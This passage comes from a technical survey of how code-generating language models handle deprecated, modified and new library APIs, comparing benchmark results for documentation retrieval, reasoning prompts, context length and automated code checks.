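| Deprecated function | 59 → 95 | 46 → 77 | 31 → 73 |
| Modified function | 77 → 87 | 44 → 58 | 35 → 50 |
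| New function | 88 → 97 | 38 → 64 | 33 → 61 |

Models handle a deprecated function relatively easily because the new name comes first in the call, and the model has often already learned the replacement. `numpy.histogram`, for instance, is much older than any of these models. A modified function usually keeps its name and changes only in a parameter or the result. By the time the model reaches the parameter, everything it has written also fits the old usage, as in the seaborn example. Ashik and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that subtle changes to a familiar interface conflict most strongly with what a model has learned.

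Their analysis of failures supports this. They analyzed the programs from their best prompt, which included the documentation and two reasoning instructions. Of 2,970 programs, 195 did not adopt the update, and 173 of those involved modified functions. GPT-5 mini sorted the 195 by cause. In 42.1%, the model had omitted the change, mostly by calling the right function without its changed parameter. Another 16.4% used only the old API, and 12.3% mixed old and new. Some of the mixed programs should have counted as adopting the update by the study's own definition, which is another reason to treat the adoption rate as approximate.

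For new functions, 63% of the non-adopting programs called a function that does not exist. The percentage sounds alarming, but it represents 12 programs out of 19, from a total of 1,067 programs about new functions. In the other seven, the model ignored the new function. GPT-4o mini did so with `numpy.unique_values`, which NumPy added in June 2024 and which returns the distinct values in an array. With the documentation in the prompt, and after instructions to reason and check its work, the model wrote:

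```
unique_values = np.unique(array)
```

The model used the new function's name for a variable but called the older `np.unique`, so the documentation clearly had some effect but did not change the call. This program also runs and produces the right values for the small array of whole numbers in the example, so running it would not reveal that the model had not followed the request.

Far more programs, 781, adopted the update but failed to run. Wrong parameters caused 26.6% of these failures, and wrong assumptions about the function's behaviour, such as its return type, caused 16%. Nearly half (47.9%) were unrelated to the update and were mostly syntax errors and other ordinary mistakes. In one program, GPT-4o mini called SciPy's new `cubature` function correctly except for the option `rule='genz-malek'`. SciPy accepts `genz-malik`, so the model got one letter of a documented name wrong,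 an error that an old habit can't explain.

GPT-5 mini classed only 56 of the 976 failed programs as using the old API, alone or mixed with the new one. Some programs with wrong parameters may also have followed the old API, but the study doesn't separate parameters from the old version from invented ones. Even if every omission and every wrong parameter is counted, the figure is about 350 programs, or 12% of all programs. With the right page in the prompt, these models more often misapplied the documentation or made an unrelated mistake than visibly fell back on the old API.

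### Reasoning first and checking afterwards

The first reasoning instruction, chain-of-thought prompting, had the model analyse the update and its documentation before writing any code. The second, self-reflection, added a checklist for after the code was written. For a deprecated function, the model had to confirm that the old function was gone, that the new one had all its required parameters, that no argument was invented and that the code was valid Python. If any check failed, it had to rewrite the program. The model checked the code by rereading it, without running it.

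| Prompt | Adoption rate (%) | Executable rate (%) | Programs that adopted the change and ran (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description and documentation | 92.9 | 66.4 | 58 |
| With chain-of-thought | 94.3 | 67.9 | 60 |
| With chain-of-thought and self-reflection | 95.1 | 73.9 | 67 |

Chain-of-thought added little to the executable rate, and adding self-reflection raised it by another 6 percentage points. Together they raised it by 7.5 points, which is the paper's headline relative gain of 11.33%. Self-reflection was tested only in combination with chain-of-thought, so its separate effect is unknown.

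A few models account for much of the improvement. Four of the eleven were DeepSeek-R1 models, small models trained to imitate the long reasoning of a larger one, and they produced about four-fifths of the additional running programs for new functions. With documentation alone, the three largest of these had executable rates of 44–47% on new functions. Chain-of-thought left those rates almost unchanged, perhaps because the models already reasoned before answering, but self-reflection raised them to 73–79%. For modified functions, 60 of the 137 additional running programs came from CodeLlama-13B, and the other models typically gained much less. A checklist adds only a few lines to the prompt, so it is worth trying, but a team should measure the gain on its own model before relying on it.

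### Two cases in which documentation lowered the executable rate

Documentation raised the executable rate in 31 of the 33 combinations of model and update type. In the other two, both involving modified functions, the rate fell from 42% to 14% for CodeLlama-13B and from 78% to 70% for GPT-4o mini.

The executable rate can fall even when more programs run, because it counts only adopting programs. That group grows when documentation leads the model to attempt more updates, and the rate can fall if the extra attempts are harder than average. When the researchers added chain-of-thought for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on modified functions, the number of adopting programs rose from 105 to 110 and the number that ran rose from 77 to 78, but the executable rate fell from 73% to 71%.

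However, the changing denominator doesn't explain the two drops with documentation. GPT-4o mini went from 94 running programs to 87, which is small enough to be chance if some tasks improved while others got worse. CodeLlama-13B went from 44 running programs out of 105 to 17 out of 119. If all 14 additional programs had failed and nothing else had changed, its rate would still have been 37%.

CodeLlama-13B could evidently use the documentation, since its rate reached 64% once the prompt included self-reflection. The smaller and larger CodeLlama models also reached about 60% and 63% with documentation alone. Ashik and colleagues don't explain the 13B model's drop. Their software extracted code from each answer by matching text patterns, so it may have extracted the wrong text if the longer prompt changed how this model formatted its answers. Reading some of the 102 failed programs would probably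 show the cause. Researchers running similar tests should also report working programs as a share of all tasks, because that denominator stays the same.

### Changed APIs in Rust

The tasks in *RustEvo²* (Liang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) are closer to ordinary requests because they describe a goal without naming the API. The researchers built them from 588 changes to Rust's standard library and 15 popular packages. To pass, a program has to work and use the intended API. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote older code with manual length checks and an unsafe memory operation, although a safer method had become available before its training cutoff. When the researchers told the model about the method, it used it. The older code still worked, so a program can fail this benchmark without being broken.

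The researchers tested five models on changes from before and after their training cutoffs. The table gives average pass@1.

| API change | Without API information (%) | With API information (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 56.1 | 70.9 |
| After the cutoff | 32.5 | 41.4 |

The information added 14.8 points for the older changes but only 8.9 for the newer ones, where the models needed more help. It multiplied the odds of passing by 1.9 for changes before the cutoff and by 1.5 for those after it. Liang and colleagues suggest that models use information more effectively when they already know something about the API. But the two rows cover different tasks, and the newer tasks may have been harder.

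A separate comparison gave models API information for 50 tasks with changed APIs and 50 with unchanged ones. Ten models averaged 54.6% on the changed APIs and 72.2% on the unchanged ones. The changed APIs were harder even with this information, possibly because the models still used them as they had learned to before the change, though the changed APIs may also be more complicated.

The hardest kind of update was a change in behaviour that kept the function's name and signature the same. Even with API information, models averaged a pass@1 of 38.0% on these updates, compared with 65.8% for functions that Rust had newly declared stable. As with modified functions in Python, the old call still looks right. It also compiles, so the compiler doesn't report the mistake.

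For a slightly different group of five models, retrieval raised the average score on changes after the cutoff from 34.9% to 48.4%. The paper compares this with 57.7% for models that received the correct information directly, but those scores are identical to the ones for the whole benchmark, so they don't show how much further better retrieval could raise the score on new APIs.

### Versions the model has already learned

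GitChameleon 2.0, the source of the seaborn example, instead tests whether a model can choose the usage that fits the library version in the prompt. Its 328 problems cover 26 Python libraries in versions from 2014 to 2023, which most of the tested models could have learned in training, so the model has probably learned both the old usage and the new one. Without documentation, the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and o1, solved 48–51% of the problems.

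Retrieved documentation raised GPT-4.1's score from 48.5% to 58.5%, and Claude 4 Sonnet had the best score, 59.4%. But the search found only about half of the relevant documents, so many of the remaining failures may be due to missing documentation. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often a model went against documentation it did receive.

Chain-of-thought was less reliable here than in Ashik and colleagues' experiment. It raised o3-mini's score from 45.1% to 50.9%, but lowered o1's from 51.2% to 41.2% and GPT-4.1 mini's from 44.2% to 24.1%. These prompts contained no documentation, so the models had no new facts to reason from, which may explain part of the difference. Showing the models the error from a failed test helped more, typically raising scores by 10 to 20 points.

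Misra and colleagues also found that changes in behaviour were the easiest API changes for models to handle, the opposite of the Rust result. Their benchmark contains few such changes, and the models had probably learned about them in training. Changes in behaviour may be hard mainly when a model has to learn about them from the prompt.

### Newer models

More recent models still have difficulty with changed APIs, though less than earlier ones. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov et al., 2026) tested models on PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy functions, some of which had changed between versions and some of which had not. Averaged over several tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 92.3 on the stable functions and 86.1 on the changed ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3 and 82.4. Extended reasoning, tested on three models, raised scores overall but did not close the gap.

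In one task, Cipollone and colleagues had models fill in a missing call in real code. Adding the library's version number to the prompt made no measurable difference, but adding a description of the function, with its name hidden, improved accuracy by 10 to 20 points. A version number can only help a model that has learned which usage belongs to which version, while a description gives the model information it can use directly. When the models chose the wrong function, it was often a real one that still exists in the requested version, so the mistake might not cause an error. The models did not receive the full documentation of a changed function, so the results show that their knowledge was outdated or confused, but not how often they would rely on that knowledge over the documentation.

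First drafts in Rust are less reliable. In *Generative Compilation*, Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026) asked models for 30 small command-line programs, each requiring a recently changed library function. Without compiler feedback, 51.7% of Claude Opus 4.8's programs and 65.0% of GPT 5.3 Codex's failed to compile. Ordinary compiler feedback reduced these rates to 6.7% and 13.3%. The experiment tests whether a model can learn about a changed API from error messages, so these failures are also weak evidence about whether models follow documentation.

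Compiler errors help less when only an API's behaviour has changed. *Update from Hell* (2026) tested coding agents that upgrade the libraries in existing projects. When tests checked a program's output, the agents often made the new code syntactically valid without working out how the results should change. Some also fixed the first compiler error they saw and left the rest of the project inconsistent.

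None of these newer studies repeats Ashik and colleagues' comparison of a short description with full documentation. GPT-4o mini, the best model in their experiment, adopted 98.6% of the updates when it had the documentation, so a stronger model has little room to improve on that measure. Its executable rate was only 76.6%, and 70% for modified functions, so a repeat with a current model would be most informative about the executable rate.

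## Choosing which documentation to retrieve and how much to include

Most of the experiments on changed APIs gave the model the correct documentation page. A working system must first find that page, often from a request that describes it poorly, and then select what else to include in the prompt.

### What to index

Indexing documentation page by page suits people, who can follow a link to the next page, better than it suits a search system. A search about the Verse button, for instance, may return the button's page without the one that lists `Subscribe`. A combined entry avoids this. Someone could write one like this, or have a script draft it from the Verse digests:

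```
button_device.InteractedWithEvent : listenable(agent)
    signals when a player uses the button
    call .Subscribe(Handler); Handler takes one agent
button_device.Disable()
    turns the button off
```

A project's own code could also be indexed. In *What to Retrieve for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation?*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had two models write missing functions in existing repositories and varied the kinds of information in the prompt. These are GPT-4o Mini's results on RepoExec, one of their two benchmarks.

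| Added to the request | Pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.62 |
| Similar code from the repository | 16.90 |
| The APIs that the solution calls | 25.63 |
| Earlier code from the same file | 29.01 |
| Same file and APIs | 37.75 |
| Same file, APIs and similar code | 29.86 |

Adding similar code to the best prompt lowered the score by nearly 8 points, even though the prompt still contained the correct APIs. On the other benchmark, CoderEval, adding similar code cut the score from 36.52% to 19.57%. Gu and colleagues suggest that a repository often contains no function that does a similar job, so the nearest match misleads the model. These results are for Python and Java, which the models already knew. In Gleam and MoonBit, where the models were getting the syntax wrong, examples from other projects usually helped more than retrieved summaries. Similar code may therefore be worth indexing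 mainly for languages the model can barely write.

### Searching in the wrong language's words

Suppose a web programmer asks for Verse code to "add an event listener to the door button". BM25, a common keyword search method, ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Epic's documentation uses "subscribe" and the type name `listenable`, which a plain keyword search treats as a different word from "listener". If "listener" does appear, perhaps on a page about sound, that page gets a large boost. `InteractedWithEvent` doesn't match "event" unless the software splits compound names. The word "button" does match, but it probably appears on dozens of pages.

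Searching by meaning isn't reliably better than keyword search for code, although it should handle synonyms better. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared BM25, a keyword search method, with two methods that search by meaning, using little-used Python libraries. When the query was unfinished code, BM25 usually found the right page more often. When it was a request in English, BM25 had the right page among its top five results only 31% of the time. GPT-4o wrote those requests with the page in its prompt, so requests from people who have never seen the page may match it even less well.

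The model's first draft can make a better query than the request, because even a wrong draft tends to resemble the right code. Eghbali and Pradel (2024), in *De-Hallucinator*, built a system on this idea. In their example, a model has to return the documents most relevant to a keyword, and its first draft sorts them by an attribute that doesn't exist:

```
return sorted(docs, key=lambda x: x.score, reverse=True)[:top_k]
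```

A search with the unfinished code finds only `find_by_keyword`, which the program already calls. A search with the draft finds `relevance(document, keyword)`, presumably because sorting by a score is close in meaning to ranking by relevance. The system adds that signature to the prompt and asks again, and the model now calls `relevance(keyword, doc)` instead of the function it had invented. The paper marks this answer as correct, although the model misapplied the documentation by reversing the arguments.

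Searching again with drafts helped only slightly. For the code model CodeGen 2.5, the share of API calls that exactly matched the original program rose from 8.3% without retrieval to 11.6% with an ordinary search and 13.4% with drafts. For StarCoder+, drafts added nothing to the 7.5% from an ordinary search. The scores are low partly because Eghbali and Pradel left out every task that a model had solved unaided. In 80 tasks they checked by hand, an ordinary search put the right reference in the prompt for 16 of at least 88 API calls, and three rounds of drafts raised that to 20. Failures usually occurred because the draft had too little in common with the right code.

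A Verse draft that calls `DoorBell.addEventListener` repeats the web programmer's vocabulary, so searching with that line alone may fail in the same way as searching with the request. But the draft probably also declares `DoorBell:button_device`, and `button_device` is an exact name from the documentation. The software could remove any names that the index lacks and search with the rest of the draft.

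Another option is to search with plain-English descriptions. AllianceCoder, a system by Gu and colleagues, uses a model to split the request into steps and describe the function that each step needs. It then compares these descriptions with ones written in advance for every function in the project. For the button, the descriptions might be "run a function when a player presses a button" and "switch a button off", neither of which contains JavaScript terms. AllianceCoder improved pass@1 by up to 20% over earlier systems.

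### How many passages to include

Each extra passage makes it more likely that the prompt contains the right one, but may make the model less likely to use it. Ignoring tasks that the model can solve without help:

share solved = chance that the right passage is included × chance of success if it is

With invented numbers, five passages beat both one and twenty:

| Passages | Right one included | Success if included | Share solved |
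|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| 5 | 85% | 74% | 63% |
| 20 | 95% | 60% | 57% |

Chen and colleagues measured this trade-off on the database library Ibis. Their four models solved 19% of tasks without documentation, 57% with the top five pages and 74% with only the right page. Some of the 17-point gap between the last two figures comes from searches that missed the right page, and some from confusion between similar functions. In one task for Polars, a library for tables, the search returned the page for the correct function, `starts_with`, along with pages for `ends_with` and three others, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B chose `ends_with`. It solved the task when given only the right page. *CodeRAG-Bench* (2024) reports a similar gap on repairs to real software. The best retrieval raised GPT-4o's score by 21 points, but the score was still 9 points lower than with the correct documents.

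The best number of passages also depends on their length and the task. Eghbali and Pradel got the most exact matches with 10 to 20 short API references when completing Python code, but the best coverage with 3 when writing JavaScript tests. When a task needs two separate passages, a search that finds each one 80% of the time, independently, finds both only 64% of the time. This is another reason to put `InteractedWithEvent` and `Subscribe` in one entry.

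### When to leave the documentation out

A model that already knows a function gains little from retrieving its documentation, and retrieving the wrong page can do harm. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) measured this in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* using CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 Python tasks that each call one function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud libraries. They called a function rare if it appeared at most 10 times in a large public collection of code, and common if it appeared more than 100 times. They counted a call as valid if it fitted the function's signature. To imitate poor retrieval, they made the search return a single page that was right only half the time.

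| GPT-4o's valid calls (%) | Rare functions | Common functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 38.58 | 93.66 | 66.40 |
| Always retrieve | 47.94 | 54.63 | 51.45 |
| Retrieve selectively | 55.43 | 94.15 | 74.60 |

Always retrieving documentation improved GPT-4o's calls to rare functions but worsened its calls to common ones so much that it would have performed better overall with no documentation. The harm depends on the quality of the search. With StarCoder2-3B, a smaller model, documentation stopped hurting calls to common functions only when the search was right more than 80% of the time.

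The selective rule starts with a draft written without documentation. The software retrieves a page only if the function's name is missing from the index or the model was unsure of it. It measures the model's confidence as the lowest probability among the tokens in the name, and counts anything below 0.8 as unsure. For example, a name whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.97, 0.91 and 0.64 has a confidence of 0.64, so the software retrieves a page. With GPT-4o, it retrieved pages for 51% of rare functions and 3% of common ones.

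Each check can catch errors that the other misses. A model can give `addEventListener` a probability of 0.99 in Verse, so the confidence check would miss it, but the index check would catch it because the name isn't in the index. The index check would pass a call to a real but wrong function, which the confidence check may catch if the model's confidence is low. Neither check would catch the seaborn mistake, in which `violinplot` is the right function and only the parameter `bw` is out of date. A simple extension would be to check parameter names against the index too.

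#### Testing a model's knowledge in advance

A team can find out beforehand which functions a model doesn't know, instead of judging each draft. In *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, Wu, Wang and Fan (2026) did this for pandapower, a Python library that simulates electricity grids. They wrote 2,080 short test questions covering all 275 of its documented functions and classes. The questions tested whether a model could tell real names from invented ones, recall signatures, understand what a function does and write a working call.

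When a request arrives, a separate ranking program estimates which functions it needs. The system then gives each piece of documentation a priority, which in simplified form is:

priority = need × gap × weight

Each entry's priority is need × gap × weight. The ranking program estimates need on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap is (0.5 − test score) / 0.5, or zero if the model scored above 0.5. The weight depends on the kind of documentation and is highest for examples. If a model scored 0.2 on recalling a signature, the gap is 0.6, and with a need of 0.9 the priority is 0.54 before weighting. The system adds entries in order of priority until it reaches a fixed token limit, with some preference for short entries.

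The table gives average first-attempt results for ten open models on 2,000 tasks.

| Documentation | Tasks solved (%) | Average prompt length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 182 |
| BM25 search | 11.0 | 4,189 |
| Selected by need and gap | 36.7 | 1,451 |
| Everything on the functions judged necessary | 38.1 | 3,513 |

The selective system did nearly as well as the fullest prompt while using 41% of the tokens, but the advance testing may have contributed little. When Wu and colleagues treated every gap as the maximum, accuracy on three models changed by at most 1.2 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Most of the benefit probably came from the rest of the system, including the ranking program and compact notes on matters such as how pandapower arranges its result tables.

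Testing a model in advance to decide which documentation it needs can also mislead. On another grid simulator, OpenDSS, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B correctly reproduced 72 of 76 names when asked about them one at a time, so the system gave it little documentation on names. But when it wrote complete programs for control devices, it called members that don't exist, such as `Tap` instead of `TapNumber`, and 17 of 18 programs failed for this reason. When the system used a broad search by meaning to retrieve documentation, 6 programs failed this way. Evidently, a model that can recall a name when asked won't necessarily use it in a program, where the surrounding code may make another name more likely.

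Across OpenDSS and a third library, PyPSA, broad retrieval beat the selective system in four of six comparisons, and the other two were inconclusive. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend using broad retrieval at first for a new library and narrowing it only after testing complete programs. That seems right for Verse too, since there are few Verse functions we can safely assume a model knows.

### Signatures, descriptions or examples

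How much of each page to include depends partly on how many tokens it adds to the prompt. Jain and colleagues always gave StarCoder2-3B the right page but varied how much of it they included in the prompt.

| Part of the page | Tokens added | Valid calls (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.80 |
| Function name | 36 | 52.73 |
| Description | 79 | 53.22 |
| Name and arguments | 53 | 86.82 |
| Description, name and arguments | 95 | 87.14 |
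| Full page | 685 | 88.75 |

The list of arguments provided nearly all the benefit. The full page added less than 2 points and used about 13 times as many tokens. But the measure favours argument lists because it checks only whether the call fits the signature. The prompt also contained just one function, so the model didn't need a description to choose between several.

Listing only the names of relevant functions saves tokens but can make a model perform worse. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, such a list lowered Llama-3.1-405B's score from 13.45% to 4.20%, though it helped several smaller models.

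The best-known evidence for code examples comes from Chen and colleagues, who tested 1,017 functions in four less common Python libraries. Each task was a program with one line missing, and the model received the earlier lines and the expected output. Adding the top five retrieved pages improved average results by 83% to 220%. The largest relative gain was on Polars, from 18% to 59% of tasks solved, and the smallest was on Ivy, from 41% to about 76%. Ivy's functions resemble those of popular machine-learning libraries, so the models started with an advantage.

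Removing the code examples from the documentation pages cut Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's scores from 66–82% to 22–39%. Removing descriptions made little difference, and removing parameter lists sometimes helped slightly. But the researchers had made each task from the example on the function's own page, so the page contained the line the model had to write. The example also made the page easy to find, because its first lines matched the unfinished program. When the model was given only the right page, without a search, removing the example lowered its scores less, from 79–90% to 56–84%.

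A fairer test used 133 Ivy functions whose pages showed a different example from the one in the task. Four of the five models did better without the example. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite solved 69% of the tasks with it and 80% without. The fifth, a model trained to reason at length, scored 85% with the example and 83% without. The other models often copied details that didn't fit. In one task, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had to call `ivy.conv1d_transpose` with the option `'SAME'` but wrote `'VALID'`, as in the example. It got the call right after the researchers added four more examples, two with each option. Several varied examples are therefore safer than one, and a single example that nearly matches the task may be worse than none.

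### Length, distraction and position

Apparent context crowding may come from the length of the prompt, misleading text or the position of the right passage, and most experiments change more than one of these at once.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, went furthest in separating the effect of length from that of distraction, and some of their tasks involved writing code. They took short Python problems from HumanEval and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the description of the function and the instruction to write it. The filler was essays in one version and blank space in another. In a third, they masked the filler so that the model could not read it or be distracted by it, which left only the extra distance. Even then, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 57.3% to 7.3% at the greatest length, and Mistral 7B's from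 34.8% to 26.9%.

The researchers also put blank space before the whole problem, which kept the description next to the instruction. Scores across their tasks still fell by up to 20%, so the distance between the description and the instruction doesn't fully explain the drop either.

The commercial models were much less sensitive. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 3.1 points on HumanEval and Gemini 2.0 lost 1.8. Gemini lost 11.0 points with only 7,500 tokens, which is hard to explain by length. The paper prints the same row of figures for Claude on HumanEval and on an adding task, so one of them is probably a copying error. The experiment is good evidence that length alone can hurt small models from 2024, but weak evidence that it matters much for a leading model today. The problems also needed no unfamiliar API, so the experiment doesn't show whether length makes a model more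 likely to fall back on a dominant language.

*Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (Arman and Molybog, 2026) found no effect of length over a much smaller range. A weak model that had to look up five settings in a description found all five whether the description had 38 words or 664. When the description left facts out, the model missed exactly those facts. So saving a few hundred words isn't worth it if the cut removes something the program needs.

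Misleading text seems to be the greater danger. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, adding five pieces of similar code undid much of the benefit of the correct APIs, though it also made the prompt longer. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which used ordinary questions instead of code, reports that each added distractor did more damage. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) keeps the answer in the prompt while adding unrelated passages, so it also changes length and content together. *MUDDLE* (2026) separates these effects better by comparing different kinds of distractor at the same length, with the right passage in a fixed place. It tests questions about documents, but researchers could do the same with API pages.

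The end of the prompt is usually a good place for the relevant passage. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* got its best answers with relevant passages there. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions about Java and COBOL code in prompts of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. In the longest prompts, accuracy generally dropped when an irrelevant piece of code came last. The models only answered questions about code, so the effect on writing code may differ.

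Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model first copies out the relevant information, and the software then puts only that text and the question into a new, short prompt. On mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's score from 35.5% to 66.7%. They did not test it on code, and it can work only if the model copies the right lines. In a long Verse conversation, the model would copy out the lines about `InteractedWithEvent` and `Subscribe`, and the software would start a new prompt with only those lines and the question.

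### Standing instruction files for coding agents

Many coding agents read an instruction file, such as `AGENTS.md`, at the start of every session. Documentation in this file reaches the model without a search, but it takes up space in every prompt, whatever the task.

Arman and Molybog tested something similar to such files by giving agents a fixed description of the source file that needed repair. On 58 tasks from real Python projects, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 33 with the problem report alone and 29 when it also had a description of about 80 words, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a smaller test on the web framework Django, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 9 of 15 tasks with the report alone, 8 with a short description added and 4 with a full one. A full description sometimes led the agent to rewrite a file that needed only a small change.

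When the agent could not read the source file, however, a good description raised the average share of tests passed to 71%, from 8% with the report alone. Descriptions also helped when they contained a rule that the code didn't reveal. In one task, an access-control program checked its rules in the order they were listed, but its designers intended it to apply them by priority, with a refusal overriding a permission of equal priority. A weak model failed all three attempts without that information and succeeded in all three with it.

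An instruction file should therefore focus on what the agent can't learn from the project. Models already know Python well, so a file about Verse might help more than these results suggest. It could state that Verse compares values with a single `=`, that it has no `=>` lambdas and that programs react to events through `Subscribe`. Lists of functions belong in the searchable index, where they are easier to keep current. If the instruction file still lists the deprecated `GetPassengers()`, the agent reads that name at the start of every session.

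### A prompt budget for the Verse button

Suppose a team allows 1,200 tokens for the button that works only once. The token counts below are invented, and the parts are listed in the order the model would receive them.

| Part of the prompt | Tokens |
|---|---|
| The file being edited | 350 |
| Next-best search results | 320 |
| Verse rules that differ from JavaScript | 60 |
| Two varied examples of subscribing to an event | 300 |
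| Combined entry for the button's event, `Subscribe` and `Disable` | 120 |
| The request, naming Verse | 50 |
| **Total** | **1,200** |

The combined entry comes just before the request, where misleading text is least likely to follow it. The other search results come early, in case the search ranked the wrong entry first. The two examples should use different devices and different handlers, so that the model has to identify what stays the same. Neither example should switch off a button, because the model could then pass a test of the prompt just by copying.

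The rules can mention the expected mistake, as in "Use `Subscribe`. Verse has no `addEventListener`." An ordinary reference page would include only the first sentence. The second sentence may increase K in the odds equation by making the wrong call less likely as well as making the right one more likely.

To fill the documentation budget, the system has the model write a draft from the file and the request. It removes `addEventListener` from the draft because the index has no such name, then searches with `button_device` and the two plain descriptions of what the program must do. The system should retrieve documentation even if the model appears confident in its draft, at least until the team has tested complete Verse programs written without documentation.

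A less selective system might send the same file and request with twelve 400-token passages and 8,000 tokens of earlier conversation. The 120 tokens that matter most would then make up about 1% of a 13,200-token prompt, instead of 10%. That percentage doesn't measure the entry's influence, and a leading model might do equally well with either prompt, so the team should test both on its own tasks.

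If the file grows to 3,000 tokens, the system should trim it to the class being edited before cutting anything from the combined entry. The model can write a handler without the rest of the file, but it has to rely on its training for `Subscribe` if the entry is missing.

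## Checking the generated code and restricting what the model can write

A good prompt makes a wrong call less likely, but the model can still write `addEventListener`. Software can catch this by checking the finished code, or prevent it by limiting which tokens the model can choose while it writes.

### Cheap checks first

The simplest check extracts every name the program calls and looks it up in the official API list, which for Verse means the digests. It takes a fraction of a second, needs no compiler and catches `addEventListener`. A better version also checks what comes before the dot. `Subscribe` is a real name, but `DoorBell.Subscribe(OnFirstPress)` is wrong because the method belongs to the button's event. The list also has to include the program's own functions, or the check will flag `OnFirstPress`.

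The compiler comes next. Tests come last because someone has to write them and the program has to run.

| Check | Errors it finds in the button program | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| API lookup | `addEventListener` | Wrong arguments, wrong syntax |
| Compiler | Also the lambda, `==`, or a handler without an `agent` | Valid code that does the wrong thing |
| Tests | A button that works twice, or never | Any behaviour that no test covers |

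This version passes the first two checks:

```
    OnBegin<override>()<suspends>:void=
        DoorBell.InteractedWithEvent.Subscribe(OnFirstPress)
        DoorBell.Disable()
```

Every name is right, but the last line disables the button before anyone can press it. A test that presses the button twice and checks that only the first press works would reveal the mistake. Many of the ArkTS repairs also compiled without solving the task.

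### One repair loop in Verse

When a check fails, the software can return the error to the model and ask for another attempt. Here is a constructed example:

| Attempt | Code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `DoorBell.addEventListener("click", ...)` | Lookup fails: no such name |
| 2 | `DoorBell.OnClick(OnFirstPress)` | Lookup fails: no such name |
| 3 | `DoorBell.InteractedWithEvent.Subscribe(OnFirstPress)`, with a handler that takes no parameter | Compiler error: wrong type of handler |
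| 4 | The same line, with `OnFirstPress(Agent:agent)` | Compiles and passes the test |

The second attempt replaces one invented call with another. Suppose the model first gave `addEventListener` a probability of 90%, `OnClick` 6%, `AddListener` 2% and the correct call, `InteractedWithEvent`, 1%. If the error message only rules out `addEventListener`, its 90% is divided among the other options in proportion to their original probabilities. `OnClick` rises to 60% and `InteractedWithEvent` only to 10%.

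The message therefore needs to contain more than the error. Before the third attempt, the software in this example adds the documentation entry for the button's event, which gives the model a real name to use. The software should also start each attempt with a fresh prompt that includes only the latest code and error from earlier attempts, so the model has fewer of its own mistakes to copy.

### Invented Rust packages

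In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) measured how often models refer to Rust packages that don't exist. They gave 2,794 tasks to six models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and checked the package names in the answers against a list of real ones, taken mainly from Rust's public registry. Of 48,494 references, 22% matched nothing on the list. The rate ranged from 16% for Gemini to 27% for Claude, and neither a larger model nor a lower temperature reliably reduced it.

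About 45% of the unmatched names were real modules, mostly from Rust's standard library, that the programs apparently treated as separate packages. `thread` was the most common. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models carry over import habits from languages such as Python, where packages and modules look alike. Of the other names that occurred more than ten times, 39% came from another language or platform, such as `queryparser` from Python.

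The 22% figure is probably too high. The ten most frequent names include `trefcell`, `tu32` and `thashset`, which look like the Rust types `RefCell`, `u32` and `HashSet` preceded by a tab that the software misread as a "t". `thread::spawn` is also valid Rust if the program imports `thread` from the standard library, so a count based on names alone can include valid code.

Changing the prompt barely helped. In three open models, the effect of adding a list of relevant packages and standard modules ranged from a 1.9-point fall in the rate to a 0.3-point rise. Asking the model to check its own package names, and to try again if it found a false one, lowered the rate by 2.2 to 3.3 points. Like the self-reflection in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, this relies on the model to notice its own mistake. A registry lookup checks the names without relying on the model, and Zheng and colleagues recommend building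 one into coding tools. They also suggest comparing the code with `Cargo.toml`, which lists the packages a Rust project downloads.

Unlike a Verse lookup, a package lookup can accept a name that an attacker has registered, because anyone can publish a package. The attacker can choose a name that models often invent and fill the package with malicious code. Checking names against a list of packages that the team has already approved is safer than checking them against the whole registry.

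### Error messages that point to the wrong line

Returning an error message to the model helps most when the message identifies the cause. In *DeepGroundRepair*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied programs whose error messages usually don't. They gave six open models (3 to 27 billion parameters) 100 tasks that involved building neural networks in three Python libraries. The table gives the percentage of programs that ran.

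| Method | TensorFlow | PyTorch | PaddlePaddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 37.8 | 17.0 | 12.2 |
| Documentation search | 36.7 | 22.7 | 8.3 |
| One retry with the error message | 51.2 | 26.5 | 19.5 |
| Documentation search and one retry | 49.0 | 31.3 | 17.8 |
| DeepGroundRepair | 58.2 | 41.2 | 31.5 |

The ordinary search helped little because it rarely found the right pages. The requests described a network, while the documentation described individual functions. For PaddlePaddle, the least widely used of the three libraries, the top ten results contained only 1% of the functions the tasks needed.

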